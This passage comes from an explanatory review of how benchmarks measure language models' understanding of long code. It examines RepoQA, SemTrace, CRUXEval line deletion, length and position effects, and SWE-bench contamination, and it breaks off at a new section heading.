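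Part of GPT-4-Turbo's gain seems more likely to be construct-irrelevant variance than better understanding. Comments add text that resembles the description, so they may draw the model towards the wrong function. The standard score would then partly measure how well the model ignores distracting text. If the gain did come from understanding, comments must have made the code harder to understand, which would be strange for a model that learned from a great deal of commented code.

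The scoring rule is another possible explanation. By default, the program includes comments when it compares a model's answer with the target, according to EvalPlus' *RepoQA*, the instructions for the benchmark's software. A model that finds the right function but leaves out its comments could therefore score below 0.8 and fail. Removing comments from the code would prevent this, assuming that the program removes them from the target as well. A May 2024 copy of the instructions on pkg.go.dev, an index of software packages, lists an option to ignore comments in scoring, so the option existed before the paper appeared. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they used it.

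Anyone who has the original answers could test this explanation without rerunning a model, by scoring the answers once with comments and once without. If GPT-4-Turbo's score rose from 76.4 to about 92, the comments would have affected its copying rather than its search.

The cause of Gemini 1.5 Flash's 35.8-point drop is clearer. Liu and colleagues looked at its failures and found that the model often kept counting the numbered placeholders instead of doing the task. The filler caused the drop, so this result doesn't measure how well the model understands code without comments.

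### Searching for syntax errors

*Bug in the Code Stack* (Lee, Sharma and Hu, 2024) is a needle test in which the needle is a syntax error, such as a missing colon, a missing quotation mark or a mismatched bracket. Each input contains one error and is made by joining short, unrelated samples of Python code to a length of between 500 and 16,000 tokens. The model has to give the error's line number and choose its type from a list of seven.

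The model has no description to match, so it cannot find the needle by looking for similar wording. The task was hard for the models of the time. GPT-4o did best of 11 models, averaging 81.2 percent, and Gemini 1.0 Pro did worst, averaging 13.9 percent. Length affected some models much more than others. As the input grew from 500 to 16,000 tokens, GPT-4o's score fell from 82 to 74 percent and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 84 to 18 percent.

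This test covers even less of code understanding than RepoQA does, although its items were harder for most models. Syntax is the grammar of a programming language, and a reader can notice a missing colon without knowing what the program does. Lee and colleagues used an ordinary checking program to remove code samples that already contained syntax errors. The samples are also unrelated, so there are no dependencies between them to understand.

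Accuracy also depended on the type of error, averaging 65 percent across the models for missing colons but only 26 percent for missing quotation marks. GPT-4o found 93 percent of the missing colons and 18 percent of the missing quotation marks, so its overall average is a poor measure of its accuracy on either type.

Lee and colleagues conclude that retrieval is much harder in code than in ordinary text, partly because GPT-3.5-Turbo was 5 to 10 times less accurate on their test than on BABILong, which scatters facts through long texts. But their test requires the model to find an error without being told what it is, while BABILong requires it to answer a question about stated facts. A fair comparison would use the same task for code and text, such as finding a misprint in a program and in a novel.

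### LongCodeU's four kinds of task

*LONGCODEU* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) criticises RepoQA for relying on a single task. It also objects to benchmarks that infer understanding from success at writing or repairing code, because a model may fail at those tasks for reasons other than poor understanding. LONGCODEU has eight tasks of four kinds, with nearly 4,000 examples from 116 Python projects and inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The projects all date from after May 2024, so the models tested are less likely to have seen them in training. *LongCodeBench* (2025) combines comprehension and repair, using real GitHub issues.

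Li and colleagues give models four kinds of task. The simplest is to list the names of all the functions in the input. The second kind is about individual functions. In one task, the model identifies the lines where a variable's value changes. In another, it finds a function from a description, as in RepoQA, except that Li and colleagues remove the functions' own descriptions from the code. In the third kind, the model identifies which functions a given function calls and which are most similar to it. It does each of these twice, starting once from a function's code and once from a plain-English requirement. The fourth kind is to find the right passage in a project's documentation.

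GPT-4o scored 86.8 at finding a function from its description, 71.6 at identifying the functions that a given function calls, and 48.9 at identifying which functions to call to meet a requirement. These scores are not strictly comparable, because some tasks have one correct function and others have several. The ranking of models is more informative, and it changed between tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder outscored DeepSeek-Coder-V2 by 71.1 to 65.2 at finding functions from descriptions, the RepoQA-like task, but lost by 30.4 to 47.3 at identifying which functions call which. Choosing between them on the description task alone would therefore favor the model that was worse at identifying dependencies.

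Input length also affected some tasks more than others. GPT-4o's score for listing function names fell from 85.4 on the shortest inputs to 31.4 on the longest, while its score for finding a function from a description barely changed, from 80.5 to 81.8. Finding one function in a large input is therefore weak evidence of how completely the model has processed the rest of it.

Li and colleagues found that when GPT-4o made mistakes on relations between functions, it often picked code that looked similar but did something different. In one example, the correct answer was `stream`, and GPT-4o gave `stream_async`, which has nearly the same structure. A model that relies on surface similarity would be expected to make this kind of mistake, but a human programmer might occasionally confuse two such similar functions too.

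In LongCodeU, Li and colleagues used another language model to decide which functions are most similar in meaning. That model converts each function into a list of numbers, and they took the five functions whose numbers were closest. A low score on this task may only mean that the two models measure similarity differently. The dependency tasks are sounder, because a program can determine from the code which functions call which.

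Li and colleagues test what code does when run, and what a change would affect, only in an appendix. In one task, the model has to identify which lines run for a given input. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 83.7 and GPT-4o 57.4, although GPT-4o had been slightly better at finding functions from descriptions. In the other task, the model has to identify which functions a change to one function affects. Li and colleagues based the answers on which functions depend on the changed one, and two developers checked them. With these tasks, the benchmark covers more of the construct than RepoQA does, but identifying that a function depends on the changed code doesn't show whether the function will still work.

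*Needle in the Repo*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, checks both the behaviour and the structure of code after models change it. The researchers had 23 combinations of models and tools carry out 21 change requests in C++ projects. In 64 of the 483 outcomes, the code behaved correctly but its structure would make it harder to maintain. Like RepoQA, the benchmark uses the needle metaphor, but models have to edit the code rather than copy it.

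### What has replaced the 2024 scores

The scores for RepoQA and *Bug In The Code Stack* date from June 2024, and developers have since replaced all the models that led those tables. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, dates the last update to RepoQA's repository to 1 November 2024. LLM Stats' *RepoQA* page, which collects reported results, lists only two models, and the better one, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, scored 85 percent. We can still use the old scores to see how the tests behave, but not to judge what current models can do.

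Simple needle tests in code soon became too easy to distinguish between models. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports that a model with only 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored 100 percent on "Needle in the Code", with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The developers introduced the test as part of an effort to help the model understand whole repositories, but a perfect score shows only that the model can find a snippet in inputs of that length.

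Newer benchmarks tend to have models answer questions about a repository they can explore with software tools. The instructions for reference answers in *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) require every important claim to be traceable to specific files and lines. *RepoNav* (2026) uses separate benchmarks for finding functions and understanding repositories. On the understanding benchmark, SWE-QA-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.5 with basic command-line tools and 88.1 with the new navigation tool, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 76.1 and 80.3. Better navigation therefore improved the answers somewhat, as one would expect if search is only part of understanding a repository.

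### A review of 445 benchmarks

The gap between RepoQA's title and its content is common in AI research. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, for benchmarks of language models. A keyword search narrowed the set to 2,189 papers, and GPT-4o mini screened out most of those. A team of 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what it was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring methods, and what its designers claimed.

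Of the 445 papers, 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 61.2 percent, the designers described an ability with several components. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For 12.3 percent, the designers took all their items from easily available data, and only 17.1 percent used any random sampling. Of the papers, 53.4 percent offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

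These figures are somewhat uncertain. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and the automatic screening may have removed some relevant papers. Most papers had one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at .52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Whether a definition is contested is also a matter of opinion. The low rate of statistical testing is less open to doubt, since a reader can usually see whether a paper reports any.

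Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define what they want to measure, measure only that, and choose items that represent the whole range of the task. They should also acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, check whether models have seen the items in training, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

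RepoQA does well on some of these points. It selects projects by stated criteria, spreads the targets across each project and draws them at random from the suitable functions. It also examines failures and finds that Gemini 1.5 Flash was counting placeholders. But it does not define code understanding or give estimates of uncertainty. Its sample represents fairly short functions with unique names in popular projects, so even the claim about retrieval needs more evidence before it can be extended to long functions or obscure code.

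To measure only the intended ability, Bean and colleagues suggest separately testing the other skills that a task requires. For RepoQA, a researcher could give the model the target function's name instead of its description and ask it to copy the function. A model that fails this version has trouble locating or copying code. If it fails only when given the description, it has trouble matching the description to the code.

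## Same code, different question: experiments on copying and execution

A model that picks out the right function in RepoQA may know what the function does, or it may only recognise the wording. One way to tell which is to keep the code the same and change the question. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2026) hid short functions in long inputs, then asked models to copy a function in one test and to predict what it returns in another.

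Copying tests lexical recall, which is locating code in the input and reproducing it verbatim. Prediction tests semantic recall, which is working out what code in the input does when run. For a sorting function, lexical recall means writing out the function, and semantic recall means giving the sorted list it returns for a particular unsorted list. If copying a function required understanding it, a model that can copy the function wherever it appears in the input should also be able to predict its output wherever it appears.

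### CRUXEval

The functions came from *CRUXEval* (2024), a benchmark by Gu, Rozière and colleagues. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and the resulting output. In output prediction, the model gets the function and the input, and has to give the output. In input prediction, it gets the function and the output, and has to give any input that would produce that output.

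One example is a function that removes every trailing "a" from a string, then every trailing "e". Given `xxxxaaee`, the first step changes nothing because the string ends in "e", and the second leaves `xxxxaa`. GPT-4 answered `xxxx`, which would be right if the steps were reversed. It had apparently recognised the kind of function but not followed the steps.

Gu and colleagues built the benchmark by having a language model, Code Llama 34B, write 102,000 functions that use common operations on strings, lists and dictionaries. They discarded any with long calculations, so that a good programmer could work out each answer in about a minute without taking notes, and drew 800 at random from the rest. Because a language model wrote the functions, many of them probably resemble code that other models saw in training, so a model may be able to guess some outputs without following every line.

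GPT-4 predicted 63 percent of the outputs when it answered directly and 82 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. Scores have since risen. Meta's Code World Model, which was trained partly on records of running programs, scores 85.0 percent on output prediction, according to *Debugging code world models* (2026). In a pilot study for *Codoku* (2026), a coding agent using the model GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, but an agent can run the code.

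### SemTrace

Štorek and colleagues designed SemTrace so that familiar patterns would not help. Each SemTrace function takes a whole number `x` and fills a list with 4 to 10 numbers. Every line sets one place in the list to `x` plus a random number between −100 and 99, and the lines come in random order. In their example, the function starts with a list of four zeros. The first line that changes it is `arr[0] = x - 43`, which fills the first place because Python counts from 0. The table shows all four lines in the order they appear, with the results if `x` is 81.

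| Line | Place it fills | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 81 − 43 | 38 |
| Second | 2 | 81 − 65 | 16 |
| Third | 1 | 81 + 88 | 169 |
| Fourth | 3 | 81 − 74 | 7 |

The function returns [38, 169, 16, 7]. A model that did the sums correctly but ignored the places would answer [38, 16, 169, 7].

Each number has 200 possible values, so even for the shortest lists, the chance of guessing every number is about 1 in 1.6 billion. But SemTrace covers very little of what programmers mean by understanding code, because its functions have no loops or conditions, and no line depends on the result of another. It tests whether a model can find each line and do a simple sum with it.

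### The position experiment

Štorek and colleagues tested six large models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and four smaller ones. Each input contained one target function and 20, 40, 60 or 80 unrelated functions, or distractors, of about 200 tokens each, so inputs ranged from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The target appeared at 11 evenly spaced positions, and the question came both before and after the code. To limit costs, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 only an eighth of the items.

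Without distractors, most of the larger models did better on SemTrace than on CRUXEval.

| Model | CRUXEval output prediction (%) | SemTrace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.00 | 100.00 |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 | 54.00 | 96.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.75 | 87.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 61.75 | 85.25 |
| Codestral 22B | 50.38 | 23.25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.87 | 12.25 |

With distractors, all six models copied CRUXEval functions with more than 95 percent accuracy at every position, but their output predictions were much less reliable. Štorek and colleagues compared each model's accuracy across positions with its best at the same input length. The median relative fall was 2.39 percent for copying, 53.36 percent for CRUXEval output prediction and 92.73 percent for SemTrace.

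On CRUXEval, accuracy fell most when the target was 60 to 80 percent of the way through the code, and this drop appeared even with only 20 distractors. Input prediction followed a similar pattern. The smaller models copied less consistently, but they also lost far more accuracy in prediction than in copying.

The researchers repeated the experiment in JavaScript and PHP with four of the models. Copying again stayed mostly stable. The median fall on CRUXEval was 34.72 percent in JavaScript and 14.35 percent in PHP. On SemTrace, it was 80.39 percent in JavaScript and 76.12 percent in PHP. The PHP figure for SemTrace is the least reliable, because several models scored zero wherever the function was. A relative fall from zero is undefined, but Štorek and colleagues plot these cases as falls of 100 percent. If the median includes them, it is too high.

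### How large are the falls?

A relative fall in accuracy can look large when a model started with low accuracy. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on SemTrace fell 100 percent, to zero, but it had scored only 12.25 percent without distractors. Comparing the best of 11 positions with the worst also produces some fall by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 12.25 percent at every position, and its errors at each position were independent, the average relative fall with 800 items would still be about 25 percent.

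Neither problem explains the result for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, which scored 85.25 percent without distractors. In the longest inputs, its SemTrace accuracy fell by 53 percentage points between the function's best position and its worst, a relative fall of 91.38 percent, so it must have scored about 58 percent at the best position and 5 percent at the worst. Even at the best position, it scored about 27 points lower than it did without distractors, and the relative fall does not include this loss.

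The difference between the falls on SemTrace and CRUXEval is harder to interpret. Štorek and colleagues attribute it to shortcuts in CRUXEval, which they test by removing lines from the functions. The scoring rule probably also contributes, because a SemTrace answer counts as correct only if every number in the list is right. Suppose a model gets each number right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will get a list of seven completely right 87 percent of the time (0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87). If its accuracy on each number falls to 70 percent, it will get the whole list right only 8 percent of the time. A relative fall of 29 percent in accuracy on single numbers therefore produces a fall of about 91 percent in the score.

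Štorek and colleagues also counted how many numbers in each list were right. By that measure, accuracy still fell towards the middle, but more smoothly. The position effect is therefore real, but the 92.73 percent figure overstates how much of the code's meaning the models lost.

### What the prediction test adds to copying

Štorek and colleagues argue that the poor predictions cannot be due to a failure to retrieve the function, because the models copied so well. But the two tests identified the function differently. For copying, the researchers put a unique six-character key at the start of every line and told the model the keys of the function's first and last lines. For prediction, the model had only the function's name, `f`. A model might be good at finding a unique key but worse at finding a one-letter name among 80 other functions.

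Two details suggest that the models often found `f`. First, many of the wrong lists contained some correct numbers, which a model was unlikely to get from any other function. Second, models from the Gemma and Llama families sometimes wrote an unevaluated expression, such as `81-43` instead of 38, more often when the function was near the middle. Štorek and colleagues marked these answers as correct because Python treats the two as equal. A model that writes `81-43` has found the right line and copied the number from it, but has not done the subtraction.

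The missing numbers remain ambiguous because the model may have overlooked a line or got the sum wrong. Asking models to copy `f` by name, with no keys, would measure retrieval more fairly.

Prediction also requires a calculation. A model had to find a line, do the sum and write the result without first writing out any steps, because the prediction prompts included an instruction to give only the output and supplied the beginning of the answer, up to the point where the output belongs. The copying prompt also supplied the beginning of the answer, but this matters less for copying, which needs no intermediate results.

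Results from newer models suggest that this restriction matters a great deal. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested models on 400 cases from 371 programs, with no distractors and no way to run the code. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol got 74.8 percent of its answers right with reasoning set to high and 25.2 percent with reasoning set to the minimum. On the easiest of the four tasks, predicting the final output for a shorter run, it got 93.0 and 46.2 percent right.

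Štorek and colleagues therefore measured how well models can use code without working through it in writing. That ability is legitimate to measure, but it is narrower than semantic recall as they define it. If the claim is that models cannot work out what code in a long input does, the ban on written reasoning adds construct-irrelevant difficulty, much like the prompt that held Claude 2.1 to 27 percent on a needle test.

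The distractors also limit the claim because they had nothing to do with the target, whereas a real project contains many functions that resemble each other. Štorek and colleagues expect related code to make prediction harder still. It might make copying harder too, so the gap between the two could grow or shrink. Chroma tested a similar contrast in ordinary text and found that one sentence that nearly answers the question lowers accuracy, and that four lower it further. Like Štorek and colleagues, Chroma found no notable effect of position on simple retrieval.

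Inputs of 16,000 tokens are also short by current standards, so the experiment cannot show whether performance is worse in the middle of a million-token input, or whether copying stays near perfect at that length.

### The GPT-4.1 exception

GPT-4.1 did not fit the pattern. It was nearly perfect on SemTrace at every position and length, but its accuracy on CRUXEval still depended on position. If SemTrace is the purer test of semantic recall, it would make more sense for position to affect SemTrace accuracy more than CRUXEval accuracy.

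Štorek and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 has memorised two-digit arithmetic, so it only has to look up each answer. To test this, they gave it versions of SemTrace with longer numbers and 80 distractors. Position still made no difference with three-digit numbers. With four digits, accuracy fell by up to 31 percentage points when the function was near the middle, and with six digits the relative loss reached 43 percent.

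Collecting new data after a failed prediction is consistent with Cronbach and Meehl's approach, but these data fit more than one explanation. Longer numbers remove memorised answers, but they also make the arithmetic harder. Harder arithmetic alone would not explain why models do worse in the middle than at the ends, since the sums are equally hard at every position. It could, however, reveal an existing weakness. A model may score 100 percent at every position on an easy task and show an effect of position only when the task is close to its limit.

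Researchers could separate these explanations by making the task harder without changing the sums. If they gave GPT-4.1 functions with 40 lines of two-digit arithmetic, it could still use any sums it had memorised, so a position effect would count against the memorisation explanation.

It is also unclear why memorised arithmetic should disqualify GPT-4.1's answers. Most programmers know or can instantly work out that 81 − 43 is 38, but they still have to read the line to learn which number to subtract and where to put the result. GPT-4.1 must have used every line of the function to return the right list. That meets Štorek and colleagues' definition of semantic recall, at least for very simple code. The exception therefore counts against a general claim that models which copy well cannot use what they copy.

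### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a retrieval test closer to the task itself in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and code writing, and inserted filler between the question and the information needed to answer it. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite both, and counted the recitation as correct only if every character matched.

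With about 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, the small model Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 points lower than without filler. Another small model, Mistral 7B, recited the code-writing problems better as the input grew, but its solutions got worse.

Du and colleagues then tried to remove the distraction by replacing the essays with blank space, but accuracy still fell. Next they masked the filler so that the model could not use it, which left only a gap between the information and the question. With a masked gap of 30,000 tokens, Llama's score for writing code fell from 57.3 to 7.3 percent and Mistral's from 34.8 to 26.9 percent. Distracting content cannot have caused these drops, and neither can failed retrieval when the model recited the problem perfectly.

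The evidence for larger models is weaker. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini only with blank space, and did not measure how well they could recite, partly because these models sometimes refused to. GPT-4o and Gemini added up numbers perfectly at every length. In code writing, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points at 30,000 tokens and Gemini lost 1.8. Claude lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, far more than the other two. Claude's reported scores for addition and code writing are identical at every length, so one set may be a copying error.

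Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had the model recite the relevant information, then gave it a new, short prompt containing only the recitation and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on mathematics problems from 35.5 to 66.7 percent, close to the 70.6 percent it scored without filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a question-answering test on which it already did fairly well. These gains do not show that reciting helps by itself, because the second prompt was also much shorter.

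Štorek and colleagues did not have models copy SemTrace functions and then solve them in a fresh prompt, but the likely result can be estimated from their figures. If Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B could copy 95 percent of the functions and then solve 85.25 percent of those, it would score about 81 percent at any position. It actually scored about 5 percent at its worst position in the longest inputs. A copying score may therefore be a better guide to execution when the software around the model extracts the relevant function before asking about it than when the model has to answer from the whole input at once.

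### Correcting for ability on short inputs

A low score on a long input may mean that length hurts the model, or that the model is bad at the task. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, propose a correction. They average a model's scores on inputs of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens and call the result its base ability, B. If the model scores S on longer inputs, its corrected score is

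LongScore = (S − B) / B

A LongScore of −0.31 means the model did 31 percent worse on long inputs than on short ones. The correction can reverse a ranking, as it did for three of the models Yang and colleagues tested on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Base ability | Average score on long inputs | LongScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4 |
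| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8 |

LongScore measures how well an ability holds up as inputs grow. Qwen had the best scores on long inputs but the worst LongScore. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, had a slightly better LongScore than Qwen but scored only half as high on long inputs. A buyer who wants correct answers therefore still needs the uncorrected score. Yang and colleagues also warn that LongScore fluctuates when base ability is low, the same problem that affects Gemma's result on SemTrace.

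Štorek and colleagues' relative falls resemble LongScore, but they compare positions at the same input length, which isolates the effect of position. A version of LongScore that uses the score without distractors as base ability would also capture the effect of length. For Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on the longest SemTrace inputs, that version would give about −32 percent at the best position and −94 percent at the worst. Reporting only one of these comparisons hides part of the loss.

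### Newer models and written reasoning

Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, and most current models can reason at length before answering. The closest tests of newer models use other tasks, so they give only indirect evidence of how well those models copy and execute code.

Some experiments suggest that long inputs now do less harm. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of meaningless words before general-knowledge and science questions. The average accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5.5, with reasoning off, changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four question sets. Individual answers were less stable, and on one set the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 12.2 points on average. The small average changes contrast with Du and colleagues' results for small models. *ATLAS* (2026) is a benchmark with inputs of up to a million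 tokens. As inputs grew from 128,000 to a million tokens, 11 of 15 reasoning models lost less than a quarter of their overall score, while non-reasoning models lost between 19.8 and 60.5 percent.

Reasoning does not fully remove the effect. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put Shakespeare's plays before difficult mathematics problems and found that reasoning models wrote much less before answering. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning fell from an average of 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5 to 67.8 percent. Most of the reduction came after the models had reached a first answer, when they would normally check it. A model working through a function in a long input might likewise be able to follow each step but skip the check that would catch a mistake.

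Position can still matter. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed school mathematics problems in the middle or at the end of inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. When the filler was other problems with worked solutions, three of the four newest models did about equally well in both places. When the filler was unanswered problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle, although three of them were using reasoning. Each condition had only 50 problems, so the exact sizes of the losses are uncertain.

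In the five older models, 76 percent of the wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end. These models may have failed to select the target and correctly solved the wrong problem. This mistake is easy to rule out with SemTrace's unrelated distractors, but it would not be in a repository full of similar functions. For code itself, *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models answering questions about long code remain sensitive to position.

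Models can also fail at execution when they don't have to search for the relevant code. In Chen and colleagues' tests without distractors, gpt-5.6-sol with high reasoning scored 77.0 percent on final outputs for longer runs, and 63.5 percent when it had to give the values of several variables just after a loop. *RepoReasoner* (2026) likewise found frequent errors when models received exactly the files they needed from a repository.

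## Missing code and missing context: experiments on shortcuts

In the position experiment, moving a function within a long input hurt predictions less on CRUXEval than on SemTrace. Štorek and colleagues suspected that models could answer many CRUXEval questions without following the code, and tested this by deleting lines. If a model answers correctly when the question depends on a deleted line, it must have found the answer some other way. Psychologists used the same logic when they gave people reading-comprehension questions without the passages.

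Researchers can also remove information that the tested ability should not require. A program does the same thing whatever its variables are called, so a model that follows the code should predict its output equally well after researchers rename them. In this test, a lower score suggests that the model was relying on the names.

Neither result alone shows how the model got its answers. It may have memorized the items during training, relied on surface cues such as familiar names, or made sound inferences from the remaining evidence. Memorization and reliance on surface cues weaken the claim that a model understands code, but sound inference arguably supports it.

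### Semantic recall sensitivity

Štorek and colleagues measure dependence on the code with semantic recall sensitivity, which is how much a model's score on a task falls when researchers remove parts of the relevant code. If R is the score with the complete code, Rᵢ is the score with incomplete version i, and there are n incomplete versions, then

Sensitivity = (1/n) × Σ (R − Rᵢ) / (R + ε)

Σ adds up the results for all n versions, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model scores 0.8 with the complete code and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 with three incomplete versions. Ignoring ε, the relative losses are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the sensitivity is their average, 0.5. It would be 0 if the missing code made no difference and 1 if the model scored zero with every incomplete version. A benchmark's sensitivity is the average over its items.

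Štorek and colleagues describe sensitivity as a property of the task, but R is one model's score, so the same task can have different sensitivities for different models. The result also depends on which lines the researchers remove. Removing one or more of the 10 lines after a function's first line can produce 1,023 incomplete versions. Only 10 of these are missing just one line, while about two thirds are missing four, five or six, so an average over all of them mostly reflects functions with about half their code missing.

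The formula is also unstable for a single function if the model answers only once, because R is then either 0 or 1. If the model gets the complete function wrong and an incomplete version right, the loss is −1 divided by ε, an enormous negative number. Štorek and colleagues avoid this by pooling many functions and reporting the relative loss for each share of lines removed.

### Deleting lines from CRUXEval

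Researchers removed every possible combination of lines after the first from the CRUXEval functions. The first line, which gives the function's name and inputs, always stayed. This produced 71,994 incomplete functions, which they gave to ten models. With half the lines gone, accuracy fell by 44.15 percent for input prediction and 59.74 percent for output prediction. At that rate, a model that predicted 60 percent of outputs correctly from complete functions would still get about 24 percent right.

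For comparison, Štorek and colleagues ran the incomplete functions through a Python interpreter. Its accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when they removed one line and was close to zero when they removed more than 20 percent of the lines. They conclude that the models compensated for missing code with patterns familiar from training. The larger models lost accuracy faster than the smaller ones, which they interpret as a sign that the larger models relied more on the code itself.

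The interpreter sets a questionable standard, however. Even its own result shows that a missing line does not always matter, because it still returned the original output about 24 percent of the time with one line gone. The missing line might have belonged to a branch that never ran for that input. When a line does matter, a reader can often work out what it was. Consider this invented function:

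```
def f(words):
    result = []
    for w in words:
        result.append(w.upper())
    return result
```

For example, a function might take `["a", "b"]` and return `["A", "B"]`. If someone deletes its line `result = []`, Python stops with an error because the function tries to add to a list that does not exist. Most programmers would notice the missing line and still predict `["A", "B"]`. That prediction requires understanding the remaining lines, but the experiment would treat it as a sign of pattern matching.

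The instructions make this problem worse because they required a plain value as the output, "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete", so a model that detected that the code would crash had no way to report it. If the missing line is `return result`, Python returns `None`. A model that answers `None` has followed the code exactly, but the study marks it wrong because only the original output counts as correct. Its lower score rightly makes it look more sensitive, but a model that was merely confused by the gap also scores lower and also looks more sensitive.

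Sound inference probably explains less of the result when half the lines are missing, because the remaining code is often not enough to reconstruct the rest. But some outputs are easy to guess, and the study does not distinguish between guesses, recognised patterns and successful repairs. It shows that models can get many CRUXEval answers right without seeing all the code, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model followed every line.

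A fairer test would use only incomplete functions that still run but return something different, and ask for the new output. If someone deletes the line that sorts a list, a model that follows the code will give the unsorted list, while one that relies on the familiar pattern will give the sorted list. SemTrace avoids the problem because its missing lines can't be inferred from the others. Even a perfect reader would have to guess which of 200 numbers a missing line contained, and so could recover the original output only about once in 200 attempts.

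### Contamination and the missing repository

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data. It can inflate scores. It is hard to avoid in tests built from public code, because developers train models on the same websites that researchers use to build the tests.

Much of the evidence concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues (bug reports and change requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass tests it cannot see. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues that software engineers checked for quality.

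In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the text of an issue and the name of the project, with no code, and asked for the path of a file that needed changing. An answer was correct only if it exactly matched a file in the real fix. They repeated the test with newer issues from the same 12 projects and with issues from seven other popular projects. OpenAI's o3 did best on the original and newer issues from the 12 projects, while Claude 4 Opus led by a point on the other seven.

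| Source of issues | Number of issues | o3's accuracy (%) | o3's accuracy when the issue contained no file paths or imports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76 | 70 |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 59 | 50 |
| Seven other projects | 245 | 55 | 47 |

These figures come from the paper's charts, and some differ from the figures in its text. The projects in SWE-bench Verified have about 760 Python files on average, so random guesses would almost never be right.

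A model could reach 55 percent on the outside projects without remembering any particular issue. Issues often name the function that fails, and programmers tend to give files predictable names. Models also learn from training how famous projects such as NumPy are organised. Using that knowledge, which regular contributors also have, is legitimate if the goal is to fix bugs in NumPy, but it would not help with a company's private code.

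The 17-point difference between SWE-bench Verified and newer issues from the same projects is better evidence of memorisation. It is too large to be chance, and knowing how a project is organised should help with both sets. The newer issues could be harder, but another of Liang and colleagues' experiments also suggests memorisation. They deleted the functions that needed fixing and asked models to write them from the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9 percent of the five-token sequences that Claude 4 Opus wrote matched the real fix, compared with 18.2 percent on the newer issues.

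Liang and colleagues also argue that models have a more general bias towards the 12 SWE-bench projects, but their chart gives little support for this. Four of the ten models named files more accurately in outside projects than in newer issues from the SWE-bench projects, four did worse and two did equally well. The advantage seems to come mainly from individual issues that the models have seen.

Newer models can recite some of those issues. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorised. Given only an item's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced fixes from short hints. This is memorisation, since nobody could infer the exact wording of a fix from an identifier.

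Such memories can raise a score directly. In one item, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1, which was correct. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it found less contamination. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, which shows that a less contaminated benchmark can still be a poor measure.

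In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such memories are. Experts revealed each issue in SWE-bench Verified to a model piece by piece, without the code, and looked in its responses for correct details they had not yet revealed. Every model showed evidence of leakage on more than 65 percent of the issues. This evidence includes correct file and function names, some of which a model might have inferred. For more than 18 percent of the issues, the models produced details of the actual fix or its tests, which are harder to explain without memory.

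### Changing the names

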